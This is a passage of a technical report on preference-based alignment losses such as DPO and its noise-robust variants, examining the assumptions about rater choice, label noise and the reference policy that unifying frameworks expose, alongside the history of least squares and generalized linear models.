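# What unifying frameworks for alignment losses reveal about hidden assumptions

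## Alignment losses and how they are derived

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a huge body of text. They then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and behave as people prefer, a stage they call post-training. In one part of post-training, a human or machine rater compares two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Training then makes the model more likely to give answers like the preferred one. The function that this training minimises is an alignment loss, which is calculated from the model's output probabilities and the raters' feedback.

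Researchers have proposed dozens of alignment losses since 2023, and several papers have since shown that many of them are special cases of one general form, called a unifying framework. Statisticians built such frameworks earlier for regression, models of choice and boosting (a way of combining many weak predictors into a strong one). They sometimes found that a familiar method relied on a hidden assumption, meaning a condition that the method's derivation or guarantee needs but that its first presentation did not state or test. This report examines what the newer frameworks reveal about the alignment losses' assumptions about human feedback, noise and the model that training starts from.

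Most of these losses are variations on direct preference optimization (DPO), whose derivation starts from an older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). We need to understand both to identify their assumptions.

### From comparisons to a reward

The data consist of comparisons, which Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) write as triplets in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*. Each triplet contains a prompt x, the winning response y_w and the losing response y_l. It records which response won, but not how much better it was.

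To get from wins to numbers, one needs a model of how raters choose. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians developed for paired comparisons decades before language models existed. Each response has one score, r(x, y), and the probability that a rater prefers response a to response b is

P(a ≻ b | x) = exp(r(x, a)) / [exp(r(x, a)) + exp(r(x, b))] = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b))

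Here a ≻ b means "a is preferred to b", and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which rises from 0 to 1. The log-odds of preferring a to b equal the difference between their scores. If the scores are equal, each response is preferred half the time. The higher-scoring response is preferred about 73% of the time with a gap of 1, and about 95% with a gap of 3. Because only the gap matters, adding the same number to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the probabilities unchanged, and DPO depends on this property.

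A reward model is a network, usually a language model with a single numerical output, that estimates these scores. Developers fit it by minimising

−E[log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))]

where E is the average over the recorded comparisons. The loss is small when the winners have much higher scores than the losers.

### The RLHF objective and its optimum

RLHF then trains the language model to score highly on the reward model. OpenAI's InstructGPT established this approach in 2022. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), InstructGPT used about 10,000 examples to teach the model to follow instructions, comparisons on 33,000 prompts to fit the reward model, and 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.

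It helps to treat the language model as a policy, written π(y | x): a probability distribution over whole responses y to a prompt x. The reference policy π_ref is a fixed model, usually the one that training starts from. RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

with the responses y drawn from π itself. The second term contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

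KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))]

which is the average, over responses that the policy produces, of the log of how much likelier the policy makes them than the reference does. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It is infinite if the policy can produce a response to which the reference gives no probability. It is also not symmetric: exchanging π and π_ref gives a different number.

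The penalty is needed because a reward model only approximates people's judgement. If the policy moves far from the kind of text used to train the reward model, it can produce responses that score well but that nobody likes. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. As Lambert explains, a larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point but leaves less room to increase reward.

This maximisation has an exact solution:

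π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Take the reference policy, multiply the probability of each response by exp(r/β), and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. The rescaling factor is Z(x), the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, goes through the proof line by line, and it is short. Some algebra turns the objective into

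−β · KL(π ‖ π_opt) + β · log Z(x)

The last term does not depend on π, so the objective is optimal when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π_opt.

The formula isn't enough to compute the policy, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible piece of text, far too many to enumerate. RLHF therefore approaches the optimum by trial and error. The model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the model's parameters.

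### Deriving DPO, and what each step assumes

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), by Rafailov and colleagues, inverts the formula that gives the optimal policy for a reward. The inverted formula gives the reward for which a policy would be optimal, so preference comparisons can train the policy without a separate reward model.

1. Suppose that a reward r(x, y) lies behind the comparisons. This assumes that *one scalar reward exists*: whatever raters care about in a response comes down to a single number, the same for every rater and against every rival response.

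2. Suppose that raters choose between a and b with probability σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)). This assumes that *choices follow Bradley-Terry*. It goes further than the first step, since responses could have true scores while raters chose by some other curve.

3. Write down π_opt, the policy that maximises the RLHF objective for that reward. This assumes that *the reference policy is fixed and gives every response positive probability*. A response with zero probability under the reference has zero probability under π_opt too, however high its reward.

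4. Solve for the reward: r(x, y) = β · log(π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x). This is algebra, though the division again needs a reference probability above zero.

5. Put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β · log Z(x), and it cancels in the difference. The sum that nobody could compute has gone.

6. Put the trainable policy π_θ where π_opt stood. This assumes that *the policy class is unrestricted*, meaning that the network can represent any distribution over responses, π_opt included.

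7. Choose the parameters θ that make the recorded labels most probable. This assumes that *labels are independent draws* from the choice probabilities of step 2, since only then is the probability of the whole dataset the product of the separate ones, and its log a simple sum.

The result is the DPO loss:

−E[log σ(β · log(π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β · log(π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)))]

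Each of the two terms inside σ is the implicit reward of a response, which is β times the log of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference. The difference between the two terms is the margin. DPO therefore still fits a reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss, but the reward model is now the policy itself.

Rafailov and colleagues stated all five assumptions, but some less prominently than others. The hidden reward, the Bradley-Terry model and the sampling of labels are in the main text. The assumption that the policy class is unrestricted appears only in an appendix, as a "general non-parametric policy class". The assumption that reference probabilities are positive appears only in the proof of a theorem, also in an appendix, while the main text has only the phrase "mild assumptions". The experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, measured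 how well the trained models performed, not whether these assumptions held.

We can minimise the DPO loss even when all five assumptions are false, but we can then no longer conclude that the result is the policy that maximises the RLHF objective. Some of the assumptions are more demanding than others. Positive reference probability holds almost automatically, because the output layer of a language model gives every possible token some probability. But *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) points out that the implicit reward is poorly calibrated wherever the reference probability is very small, which is a concern for long responses. Independence is stricter than necessary. If one rater labels a hundred pairs, those labels are probably correlated, but with enough raters the averages still converge to the right choice probabilities. The main harm is that the data look more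 informative than they are. The assumption of an unrestricted policy class is false for every real network, and DPO and RLHF can then produce different policies.

The loss depends on the two responses only through the margin. Lambert derives its gradient, which raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with a weight of σ(−margin). This weight is close to 1 when the model has the pair in the wrong order and close to 0 when it has the order right by a wide margin. But the network shares its parameters across all responses, and the loss also falls if both probabilities drop and the loser's drops faster. Lambert shows a run on a small model from Olmo, an open model family from the research institute Ai2, in which the margin widens while the log-probability of the winning responses drifts down. When both responses lose probability, it has to go to other text, which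 may be text that no rater compared.

### A worked example

In a simple example, a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, which are equally likely under the reference policy. Raters prefer A 80% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap between A and B is the log-odds of preferring A, which is ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39.

The optimum multiplies the reference odds, here 1 to 1, by exp(ln 4 / β), which is 4 raised to the power 1/β.

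| β | Odds of A over B at the optimum | Probability of A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 to 1 | 66.7% |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 16 to 1 | 94.1% |
| 0.1 | about 1,050,000 to 1 | 99.9999% |

At β = 1, the optimal policy is a compromise between staying at the reference and always answering A. If B's reward is 0 and A's is 1.39, a policy that stays at the reference has an average reward of 0.69 and no divergence penalty. A policy that always answers A has a reward of 1.39 and a penalty of ln 2, or 0.69, so its net value is also 0.69. The 80/20 policy has an average reward of 1.11 and a penalty of 0.19, for a higher net value of 0.92.

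DPO's average loss is −0.8 · log σ(m) − 0.2 · log σ(−m), where m is the margin. This is lowest when σ(m) = 0.8, which means m = ln 4. The reference probabilities are equal and cancel, so m = β · log(π(A)/π(B)), and the odds are again 4 to the power 1/β. DPO and RLHF agree exactly because all five assumptions hold in this example.

In the second row, the policy copies the raters' split only because β is 1 and the reference is even. At 0.1, the default in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the policy almost never produces the response that one rater in five preferred. The raters' votes are the same in every row of the table, so whoever set β decided how often the policy gives the minority's preferred response.

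### Preference losses in post-training in 2026

DPO was a standard stage of open post-training in 2024 but is less so now. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, list it in the recipes for Llama 3, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3. They show no DPO stage for DeepSeek R1 and V4, Kimi K2.5 or GLM-5, which rely on large-scale reinforcement learning, much of it with rewards that a program can check. In the accompanying conversation, Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Timbers says that most leading developers now feed preferences into the reward used during reinforcement learning instead. Lambert guesses that DPO was good at fixing small flaws left by training on other models' outputs, and that better pipelines leave fewer of them. Timbers suspects that fashion also played a part, since Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super kept a traditional RLHF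 stage and gained a lot from it. No controlled experiment supports either explanation.

Lambert's book, three months later, still describes DPO and its relatives as widely used, mostly because they are simple, though it acknowledges that reinforcement learning does slightly better in head-to-head comparisons. They are easy to find outside the largest laboratories. OpenAI offers DPO as a fine-tuning service, which *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) used to train GPT-4.1-mini with β values from 0.05 to 2. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports a DPO-style preference stage, with a variant loss, for a new open model. New losses also keep appearing. *GAW-PO* (2026) proposes one that weights individual tokens and tests it on about 209,000 comparisons from Olmo 3's data. A developer who drops DPO but fits a reward model to comparisons in the usual way still makes DPO's first two assumptions, the single score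 and Bradley-Terry.

Preference labels have changed more than the losses have. According to Lambert, most popular DPO datasets now contain synthetic preferences judged by a strong model. Others use no judge. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes 125,000 of Olmo 3's pairs, in which the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's response is always preferred to the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's. Such labels are hard to interpret as samples from anyone's choice probabilities. If the larger model's response always wins, the Bradley-Terry reward gap is the log of 1/0, so no finite reward fits. Training on these pairs still works well in practice, which suggests that the seven-step derivation doesn't fully explain why DPO works.

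### How a framework exposes an assumption

Putting several losses into one formula can bring an assumption to light in three different ways, and they differ in how much they prove.

The mildest is to show *a setting that earlier methods fixed without comment*. RLHF and DPO both measure the distance from the reference with the KL divergence. Raheja and Pochhi place it in a larger family, the f-divergences, each of which averages some convex function f of the ratio π/π_ref over responses from the reference. The choice of f affects the tradeoff between concentrating on a few good responses and keeping the full variety. Using the KL divergence therefore needs a justification, though it may well be the right choice.

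A framework can also identify *a condition without which an equivalence fails*. This is a stronger result because it comes with cases in which the methods differ. Raheja and Pochhi report such a theorem by Song and colleagues about coverage, meaning how much of the range of possible responses the data include. Methods that learn from a fixed set of comparisons, such as DPO, are guaranteed to converge on the optimal policy only if the data cover the responses of every policy they might consider. Reinforcement learning needs coverage only for the optimal policy, since it generates new responses during training and can get scores for them. None of the five assumptions above is about coverage. The derivation uses choice probabilities for every pair of responses, as if the data supplied them all.

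A framework can also show that *a stated justification was not needed*. DPO derives its loss from the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that raters choose between responses according to hidden scores. But −log σ(margin) is also the ordinary logistic loss for predicting which of two items won, and using it for prediction doesn't require that assumption. Raheja and Pochhi write the general loss as Ψ(margin), for a convex function Ψ. DPO is the case Ψ(z) = −log σ(z). SLiC-HF, a rival from 2023, is the case Ψ(z) = max(0, 1 − z), which is zero once the winner leads by enough and doesn't come from Bradley-Terry. If the two methods rank responses about equally well, Bradley-Terry was not what made the ranking work. It would still be needed to interpret the margin as log-odds or to claim that DPO finds the RLHF optimum.

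Claims that one method is a special case of another also need checking. In Raheja and Pochhi's general formula, the margin contains the reference policy. In SLiC-HF, as Liu and colleagues write it, the ranking term is max(0, δ − log π_θ(y_w | x) + log π_θ(y_l | x)), which has a fixed target δ and no reference policy. A second term rewards the model for imitating a good response. The two ranking terms match only if the reference policy assigns both responses the same probability (δ is then 1/β), and the general formula has no imitation term.

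## Noise assumptions, from least squares to noise-corrected preference losses

The Bradley-Terry model is a noise assumption as well as a theory of choice, because it specifies how often raters should prefer the lower-scoring response. A loss function can imply such an assumption even if nobody states it. The oldest example is least squares, which Legendre published in 1805 as a convenient way to fit comet orbits, without a theory of errors.

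### Least squares and the normal distribution

Astronomers with several measurements of one quantity usually took the arithmetic mean. In *Theoria Motus* (1809), Carl Friedrich Gauss built a theory by working backwards from this practice. He asked which distribution of errors would make the mean the most probable value of the quantity.

Suppose that the true value is μ, that the measurements x_i have independent errors, and that an error of size z has probability density φ(z). If every value of μ is equally plausible beforehand, the most probable one maximises the product of the terms φ(x_i − μ). Setting the derivative of the log to zero gives

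Σ ψ(x_i − μ) = 0, where ψ = φ′/φ

Gauss required the mean to solve this equation for every possible set of measurements. With two measurements, the deviations from the mean are a and −a, so ψ(−a) = −ψ(a). With n measurements, one can deviate by (n − 1)a while the others deviate by −a each, so ψ((n − 1)a) = (n − 1)ψ(a). The only continuous functions that satisfy this for every n and a have the form ψ(z) = −kz. The density is then proportional to exp(−kz²/2), which is the normal distribution. Maximising the product therefore means minimising the sum of squared errors.

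So anyone who averages to get the most probable value is implicitly assuming normal errors. This argument is not evidence that real errors are normal. In 1774 Laplace had proposed a different law, in which an error z has density proportional to exp(−m|z|). Under that law, the most probable value is the median and the matching loss is the sum of absolute errors. For the measurements 10, 11, 12, 13 and 54, the mean is 20 and the median is 12. They differ this much because a measurement's pull on the estimate grows in proportion to its distance under squared error but is the same at any distance under absolute error.

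In the 1820s Gauss gave a second justification for least squares that did not assume normal errors. He showed that if errors average zero, have equal variance and are uncorrelated, least squares has the smallest variance of all unbiased estimates (those correct on average) that are weighted sums of the data. Normality is therefore sufficient to justify least squares but not necessary. If the errors are also normal, no unbiased estimate of any kind has smaller variance.

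### Generalized linear models and the fixed variance

By the middle of the twentieth century, statisticians had separate regression methods for measurements, counts and yes-or-no outcomes. Nelder and Wedderburn (1972), in *Generalized Linear Models*, put them into one scheme with three parts. The outcome has a distribution from a particular family, which includes the normal, Poisson and binomial. The explanatory variables enter through a weighted sum. A link function connects the mean outcome μ to that sum. All the models can be fitted with the same algorithm, repeated weighted least squares.

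| Outcome | Usual link | Variance when the mean is μ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measurement (normal) | μ | a constant, estimated from the data |
| Count (Poisson) | log μ | μ |
| Share of n yes-or-no trials (binomial) | log(μ/(1 − μ)) | μ(1 − μ)/n |

The right-hand column gives the variance function. Only the normal row has a variance parameter to estimate, because in the other two rows the mean determines the variance. A Poisson model that predicts an average of 10 accidents also predicts a variance of 10. If the real variance is 25, the model's standard errors are too small by a factor of about 1.6, and weak effects look firmly established. Statisticians call this excess variance overdispersion, and it is common because the causes of accidents or illnesses vary in ways that the explanatory variables miss.

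Wedderburn showed in 1974 how to drop the fixed relation. The equations that fit a generalized linear model use only the mean and the variance function:

Σ (y_i − μ_i)/V(μ_i) · ∂μ_i/∂b = 0

where y_i is an outcome, V is the variance function and b is a coefficient. One can solve them without claiming that the data are Poisson or binomial, and estimate a constant multiplier on V from the spread of the data. Wedderburn called the function behind these equations a quasi-likelihood. One of his examples was the percentage of barley leaf covered by a disease, which is not a count of trials at all. If the formula for the mean is right, the coefficients still converge to the true ones even when V is wrong, though the standard errors then need correcting.

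### Bradley-Terry as logistic regression

Binomial regression with the log-odds link is logistic regression, and Bradley-Terry is a special case of it. In a comparison of a with b, the explanatory variable is +1 for a, −1 for b and 0 for every other response. The weighted sum is then the score of a minus the score of b, and the link sets it equal to the log-odds that a wins. The model has no intercept, so it assumes that raters do not favour whichever response they see first. DPO has the same structure, with implicit rewards as the scores. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual page for a widely used training library, presents the default loss as a way "to fit a logistic regression".

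Preference losses therefore make the assumptions in the binomial row of the table, including its fixed variance. Preference data with one label per pair cannot contradict that variance, as accident data can for a Poisson model, because any outcome that is always 0 or 1 and averages p has variance p(1 − p).

Suppose half the raters choose A over B 90% of the time and the other half choose A 10% of the time. A single label from a random rater is A half the time, as it would be if every rater were indifferent. Ten labels from each rater would reveal the split, since each rater's count of As would usually be near nine or near one. The variance of that count across raters would be 16.9, against 2.5 if all were indifferent. One label from each of ten different raters would not reveal the split, because each label would still have an even chance of being A. The split's effect on the fitted score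 is a question about pooling judgements, but overdispersion, the usual warning sign, is missing from most preference datasets by design.

### Weak preferences and mistaken labels

If 82% of labels favour A, the reward gap under the Bradley-Terry model is ln(0.82/0.18), or 1.52, which is a moderate preference. A gap of that size produces 18% of labels for B, so the model does not treat them as errors. But raters also misread answers, click the wrong button or rush, and a dataset with many such mistakes could show the same 82%.

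Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, describe slips with one extra number. A rater first chooses according to Bradley-Terry, and then the label flips with probability e, which is below one half and the same for every pair. If the true probability that A wins is p, the observed probability is

q = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

With p = 0.9 and e = 0.1, q is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82. The true reward gap is ln 9, or 2.20, but fitting Bradley-Terry to the labels gives 1.52.

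| True probability that A wins | Observed, with e = 0.1 | True reward gap | Apparent gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 2.20 | 1.52 |
| 0.99 | 0.892 | 4.60 | 2.11 |
| 0.999 | 0.899 | 6.91 | 2.19 |

Small gaps shrink by about a fifth and large ones by much more, because no observed probability can exceed 1 − e. Changing β can't undo this, since β rescales all gaps equally. But flips at a uniform rate never reverse a majority, so q is above one half exactly when p is. In the two-response example from the previous section, with an even reference policy and β = 1, the flips lower the policy's probability of answering A from 90% to 82%. At β = 0.1, both probabilities are above 99.999%. So with unlimited labels and an unrestricted policy, uniform flips distort the strength of preferences but not their order. With few labels they do more harm, because the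 signal is weaker.

A single pair cannot show whether 82% means a weak preference or a strong one with flipped labels, but three pairs sometimes can. Under Bradley-Terry, the gap from a to c must equal the gap from a to b plus the gap from b to c. Flipped labels break this equality. Suppose the gaps from a to b and from b to c are both 2.20. The true probabilities for a over b, b over c and a over c are then 0.9, 0.9 and 0.988. With a flip rate of e = 0.1, the observed probabilities are 0.82, 0.82 and 0.890, which give apparent gaps of 1.52, 1.52 and 2.09. The cycle sum, which adds the log-odds of a over b, b over c and c over a, is 0.94, whereas Bradley-Terry requires zero.

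The flip rate then follows from the three vote shares. Write u for the lead in a pair, 2q − 1. Flips multiply every true lead by 1 − 2e, and combining this with the Bradley-Terry rule for the third pair gives

(1 − 2e)² = u_ab · u_bc · u_ac / (u_ab + u_bc − u_ac)

In the example, the leads are 0.64, 0.64 and 0.780, the right-hand side is 0.64, and the formula gives e = 0.1. It fails if any two of the three responses tie, because the numerator and denominator are then both zero.

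This takes a lot of labels. With 100 on each of the three pairs, the standard error of the cycle sum is about 0.49, so a sum of 0.94 is just short of two standard errors. It also relies on Bradley-Terry being exactly right. A population of raters who never slip but choose by the curve e + (1 − 2e)σ(gap) would produce identical data. Without separate evidence of slips, such as asking the same rater again, "error" here means only a particular departure from the logistic curve. Im and Li, in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analyse mislabelling and raters' uncertainty as different kinds of noise.

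### What cDPO and rDPO assume about the flip rate

Two corrections to DPO use e directly. Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, proposed conservative DPO (cDPO) in 2023. Chowdhury and colleagues proposed robust DPO (rDPO). With m for the margin of the recorded winner over the recorded loser, the losses for one label are

cDPO: −(1 − e) · log σ(m) − e · log σ(−m)

rDPO: [−(1 − e) · log σ(m) + e · log σ(−m)] / (1 − 2e)

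The two losses differ in a sign and a divisor, and they move the fitted preference in opposite directions. Chowdhury and colleagues designed rDPO so that its average over random flips equals the DPO loss on the clean labels. A third option is the negative log-likelihood of the flip model, −log(e + (1 − 2e)σ(m)). The table shows where each loss has its minimum when labels are plentiful and 82% of them favour A. The last column gives the gradient weight at large margins, which measures how strongly a label keeps widening its own margin.

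| Loss, with e set to 0.1 | Fitted probability that A wins | Reward gap | Weight at a very large margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO (no e) | 0.82 | 1.52 | 0 |
| cDPO | 0.756 | 1.13 | −0.1 |
| rDPO | 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.125 |
| Flip-model likelihood | 0.90 | 2.20 | 0 |

If the flip model is true, cDPO makes the distortion worse, because it shrinks the observed 0.82 as if the flips had not happened yet. cDPO makes more sense if every pair has one truly better response and one label, and e is the chance that the label names the wrong response. Then 1 − e is the right confidence to place in a label, and cDPO stops raising the model's confidence once it reaches that level. The fitted number here is confidence in the label and does not measure the share of raters who prefer A.

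rDPO recovers the true 0.9, but only if e is right. With e set to 0.2, it would need a fitted probability of (0.82 − 0.2)/0.6, or 1.03. No such probability exists, and the loss falls forever as the margin grows. For a pair with a single label this happens at any positive e. Chowdhury and colleagues prove their guarantees for parameters within a fixed bound, which keeps the margin finite. They also assume that e is known and suggest choosing it by cross-validation in practice. They object to the flip-model likelihood because its average value differs from that of the clean DPO loss, but as the table shows, its minimum is in the right place anyway. Matching the clean loss on average is thus one way to correct for flips, and it isn't a necessary one.

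Even a perfect correction cannot restore the information lost to label noise. For policies whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, Chowdhury and colleagues' bound implies that rDPO needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels as DPO on clean data, which is 1.6 times as many at e = 0.1 and 25 times at e = 0.4.

The main rDPO experiment trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews from 10,000 pairs, with 40% of the labels flipped. A sentiment classifier scored the reviews from 0 to 1. After 1,000 steps, rDPO averaged 0.99, the same as DPO trained on clean labels. DPO trained on the noisy labels averaged 0.88, and cDPO averaged 0.83. A second experiment used Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogue data (HH), where the true flip rate is unknown. Of the four values of e tried, 0.1 worked best. With Llama 2 7B as the model and GPT-4 as the judge, the improvement in win rate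 over the starting model was 51% for rDPO, 46% for DPO and 39% for cDPO.

The film-review test suits the correction well. The classifier chose the winner of every pair, and the researchers kept only pairs that it rated as clearly different. So no pair had a split vote before the flips, and every disagreement in the data was an error. Because the data contained no weak preferences, the experiment could not show whether rDPO preserves them.

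Few users will know the flip rate in their data. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, a single setting between 0 and 0.5 controls both corrections for the whole dataset. For cDPO it defaults to 0, which is plain DPO.

### Losses that discount implausible labels

Some newer methods avoid setting e. They instead address how much one bad observation can influence the fit, which is also what separates the mean from the median. DPO weights each label by σ(−m), which never exceeds 1, so a label's influence is bounded, as it is with absolute error. The exponential loss used in boosting has no such bound and is more sensitive to mislabelled examples. Even so, DPO still gives the most weight to the labels that look most wrong.

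Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, ask for a stronger property, which statisticians call redescending. A label's influence should return to zero as the label becomes extremely implausible. They prove that DPO, cDPO, rDPO, IPO (which uses a squared error on the margin) and Dr. DPO (which gives less weight to pairs with a high loss) lack this property. The flip-model likelihood, which is not on their list, has it. Its loss for a single label cannot exceed −log e, so the loss levels off as the disagreement grows.

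Their own method, Hölder-DPO, minimises the average of

−(1 + γ) · σ(m)^γ + γ · σ(m)^(1+γ)

where γ is a positive number that the user sets, 2 by default. At γ = 2 the gradient weight is 6σ(m)²σ(−m)². It is largest when the model is undecided, and at a margin of −5 it has fallen to less than a thousandth of that. DPO's weight there is 0.99.

The minimum of the loss at different values of γ shows what the method assumes. At γ = 1 the loss equals (1 − σ(m))² − 1, which is squared error on the predicted probability, shifted by a constant. This is a proper loss, meaning that its average is lowest at the true probability, so a pair with an 82% majority gets a fitted value of 0.82. At γ = 2, the default, the losses for a label and its opposite always add up to −1. Uniform flips therefore multiply the average loss by 1 − 2e and subtract a constant, which leaves the minimum in place whatever e is,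 an advantage over rDPO. But the same symmetry puts the minimum at certainty for any majority, so a 60% preference and a 99% preference both drive the margin upward without limit. The full divergence from which Fujisawa and colleagues start would have its minimum at the true probability, but they train with an approximation that they themselves call coarse.

The theory makes the same assumption in another form, "tail contamination", which means that the true model gives flipped labels a probability close to zero. This usually holds for a flipped label on a pair that raters split 99 to 1, but not on one they split 60 to 40. So the method can find errors more easily when preferences are stronger.

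Hölder-DPO works well where preferences are strong. In a film-review test like Chowdhury and colleagues', with 40% of the labels flipped, raising γ from 1 to 2 increased the average reward from 0.90 to 0.94. On OASST1, a multilingual dialogue dataset, with 40% of the labels flipped and an 8-billion-parameter Ministral model, GPT-4 preferred Hölder-DPO's answers to the dataset's preferred responses 63% of the time, against 61% for Dr. DPO, 58% for DPO and 57% for rDPO. The order was the same with a 12-billion-parameter model. rDPO did slightly worse than DPO, the loss it corrects, even though it was designed for labels flipped at a fixed rate, as they were in this test.

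Fujisawa and colleagues also use the trained model to estimate how many labels are wrong, and put the figure for Anthropic's HH data at about 25%. There are two reasons not to read this as a count of mistakes. First, the estimate depends on γ, which the user chooses. In the film-review test with 40% of labels flipped, it was 24% at γ = 2 and 44% at γ = 8. Second, when they inspected the pairs that the method flagged in HH, they found many harmful requests to which both responses gave the information. Two raters could disagree about such a pair without either making a mistake. The method is still a useful filter, even if some of the pairs it flags are not mistakes. Removing them improved every method they tried, and plain DPO on the cleaned data beat Hölder-DPO on the raw data.

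*Square χPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also uses the squared error that appears at γ = 1. It builds on χPO, a variant of DPO that adds the ratio π/π_ref to its logarithm in the implicit reward and so penalises large departures from the reference more heavily. Square χPO replaces χPO's log loss with the squared difference between the predicted probability and the label. This squared difference never exceeds 1, so a bad label can do only limited damage.

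Boundedness lets Zhou and colleagues prove guarantees under Peter Huber's harsher noise model. In this model, each label has probability α of coming from an arbitrary distribution, which can differ from pair to pair and could be chosen by an adversary. At α = 0.1, a pair with a true preference probability of 0.9 can have an observed probability anywhere from 0.81 to 0.91. For a pair at 0.55, the observed probability can fall to 0.495, which reverses the majority. Uniform flips at the same rate cannot reverse a majority, so a guarantee against them is weak evidence of robustness to deliberate tampering.

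### Whether errors strike every pair equally

A uniform, known flip rate is exactly right in one setting, where a developer protects raters' privacy by having software flip each label at random before storing it. With a privacy parameter ε, the flip probability is 1/(1 + exp(ε)), or about 12% when ε is 2. Zhou and colleagues correct for the flips by coding labels as +1 and −1 and multiplying them by 1/(1 − 2e), where e is the flip probability, which restores the true average lead. They find that tampering does more damage after the privacy step than before it. This is probably because the multiplier then enlarges the tampering too.

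The assumption that all pairs share one flip probability is hard to defend for human mistakes. People presumably make more mistakes when answers are long, technical or nearly equal than when the better answer is obvious. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye et al., 2025) therefore gives each pair its own flip probability. Its method, FA-DPO, uses the flip-model likelihood and predicts each pair's flip probability e with a logistic regression on the two responses' lengths, their probabilities under the policy and their implicit rewards. Training alternates between updating this regression and updating the policy.

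With 40% of the labels flipped in the UltraFeedback dataset, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with FA-DPO ranked 71% of clean test pairs correctly, compared with 52% for DPO, 54% for cDPO and 48% for rDPO. Llama 3.1 8B reached 79% with FA-DPO and 65% with DPO. The differences in generated text quality were smaller for Pythia, which won 70% of comparisons against its starting model after FA-DPO and 64% after DPO.

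However, the simulation favours the method. Xu and colleagues generated the flips with a logistic model on the same kinds of features that FA-DPO uses, and flipped a label whenever the modelled probability passed 0.8. This reversed every label for some recognisable types of pair and none for the rest. They restricted FA-DPO to the length features in these runs so that it could not match the flipping model exactly. But a uniform correction could not correct for such a pattern, and it is not known whether human errors follow a similar one.

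Giving each pair its own flip rate also makes it hard again to tell error from weak preference. An observed preference of 82% could mean a true preference of 82% with no flips, 90% with 10% flips, or 100% with 18% flips. The choice among these depends only on the limits on what the regression and the policy can represent. Xu and colleagues prove that the policy converges to the right preferences if the flip probabilities are known, and that the flip probabilities converge if the policy already has the preferences right. Neither theorem covers learning both from the same labels, which is what the algorithm does. *RE-PO* (2026) goes further and infers the probability that each label is correct, using expectation-maximization, which alternates between estimating hidden quantities and refitting the model. It too needs information beyond the label itself to infer those probabilities.

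More labels per pair would supply some of the missing information. In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) start from an estimated vote share q for each pair, which can come from several raters or from repeated queries to a language model. Their method, DPO-PRO, trains against the least favourable probability within √(ρq(1 − q)) of q, where a larger ρ means more caution. This distance is proportional to the binomial standard deviation, which is largest when votes are evenly split, so the policy becomes less confident mainly on pairs with split votes.

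The results for DPO-PRO are mixed. On UltraFeedback, with a reward model doing the scoring, it does not beat its rivals at every noise level, although Kim and colleagues write that it does. At a flip rate of 0.3, its best win rate is 27.8%, compared with 28.2% for DPO and 29.1% for Dr. DPO. It leads at a flip rate of 0.6, with a best win rate of 24.1% against 21.8% for DPO, but at that rate most clear preferences in the training data are wrong, and a method gains by learning less from them. In a second task, designing reward functions for a maternal health programme, DPO-PRO won 64% of comparisons with 30% flips and only 35% with none. Noise should not help, so that comparison is probably too unstable to be strong evidence.

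Kim and colleagues also show that their method, DPO-PRO, is identical to DPO on ordinary preference data. When a pair has a single yes-or-no label, q is 0 or 1, so the distance √(ρq(1 − q)) is zero.

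## Models of choice and what they assume about the person choosing

A vote share reflects both how good the options are and how erratically people choose, and separating the two requires a theory of choice. From the 1920s onward, psychologists, statisticians and economists proposed various such theories, several of which lead to the Bradley-Terry formula. These justify the formula in different ways, so comparing them shows which assumptions about a rater it needs.

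### From Thurstone to Luce

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that the impression an object makes on a person varies from one occasion to the next. Each impression is a fixed scale value u plus a random disturbance, and a person comparing two objects picks the one that makes the stronger impression at that moment. In the simplest version, Case V, the disturbances are normal and have equal variance. The probability that a beats b is then Φ((u_a − u_b)/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two disturbances. Thurstone assumed the normal curve only tentatively and suggested that others try triangular distributions.

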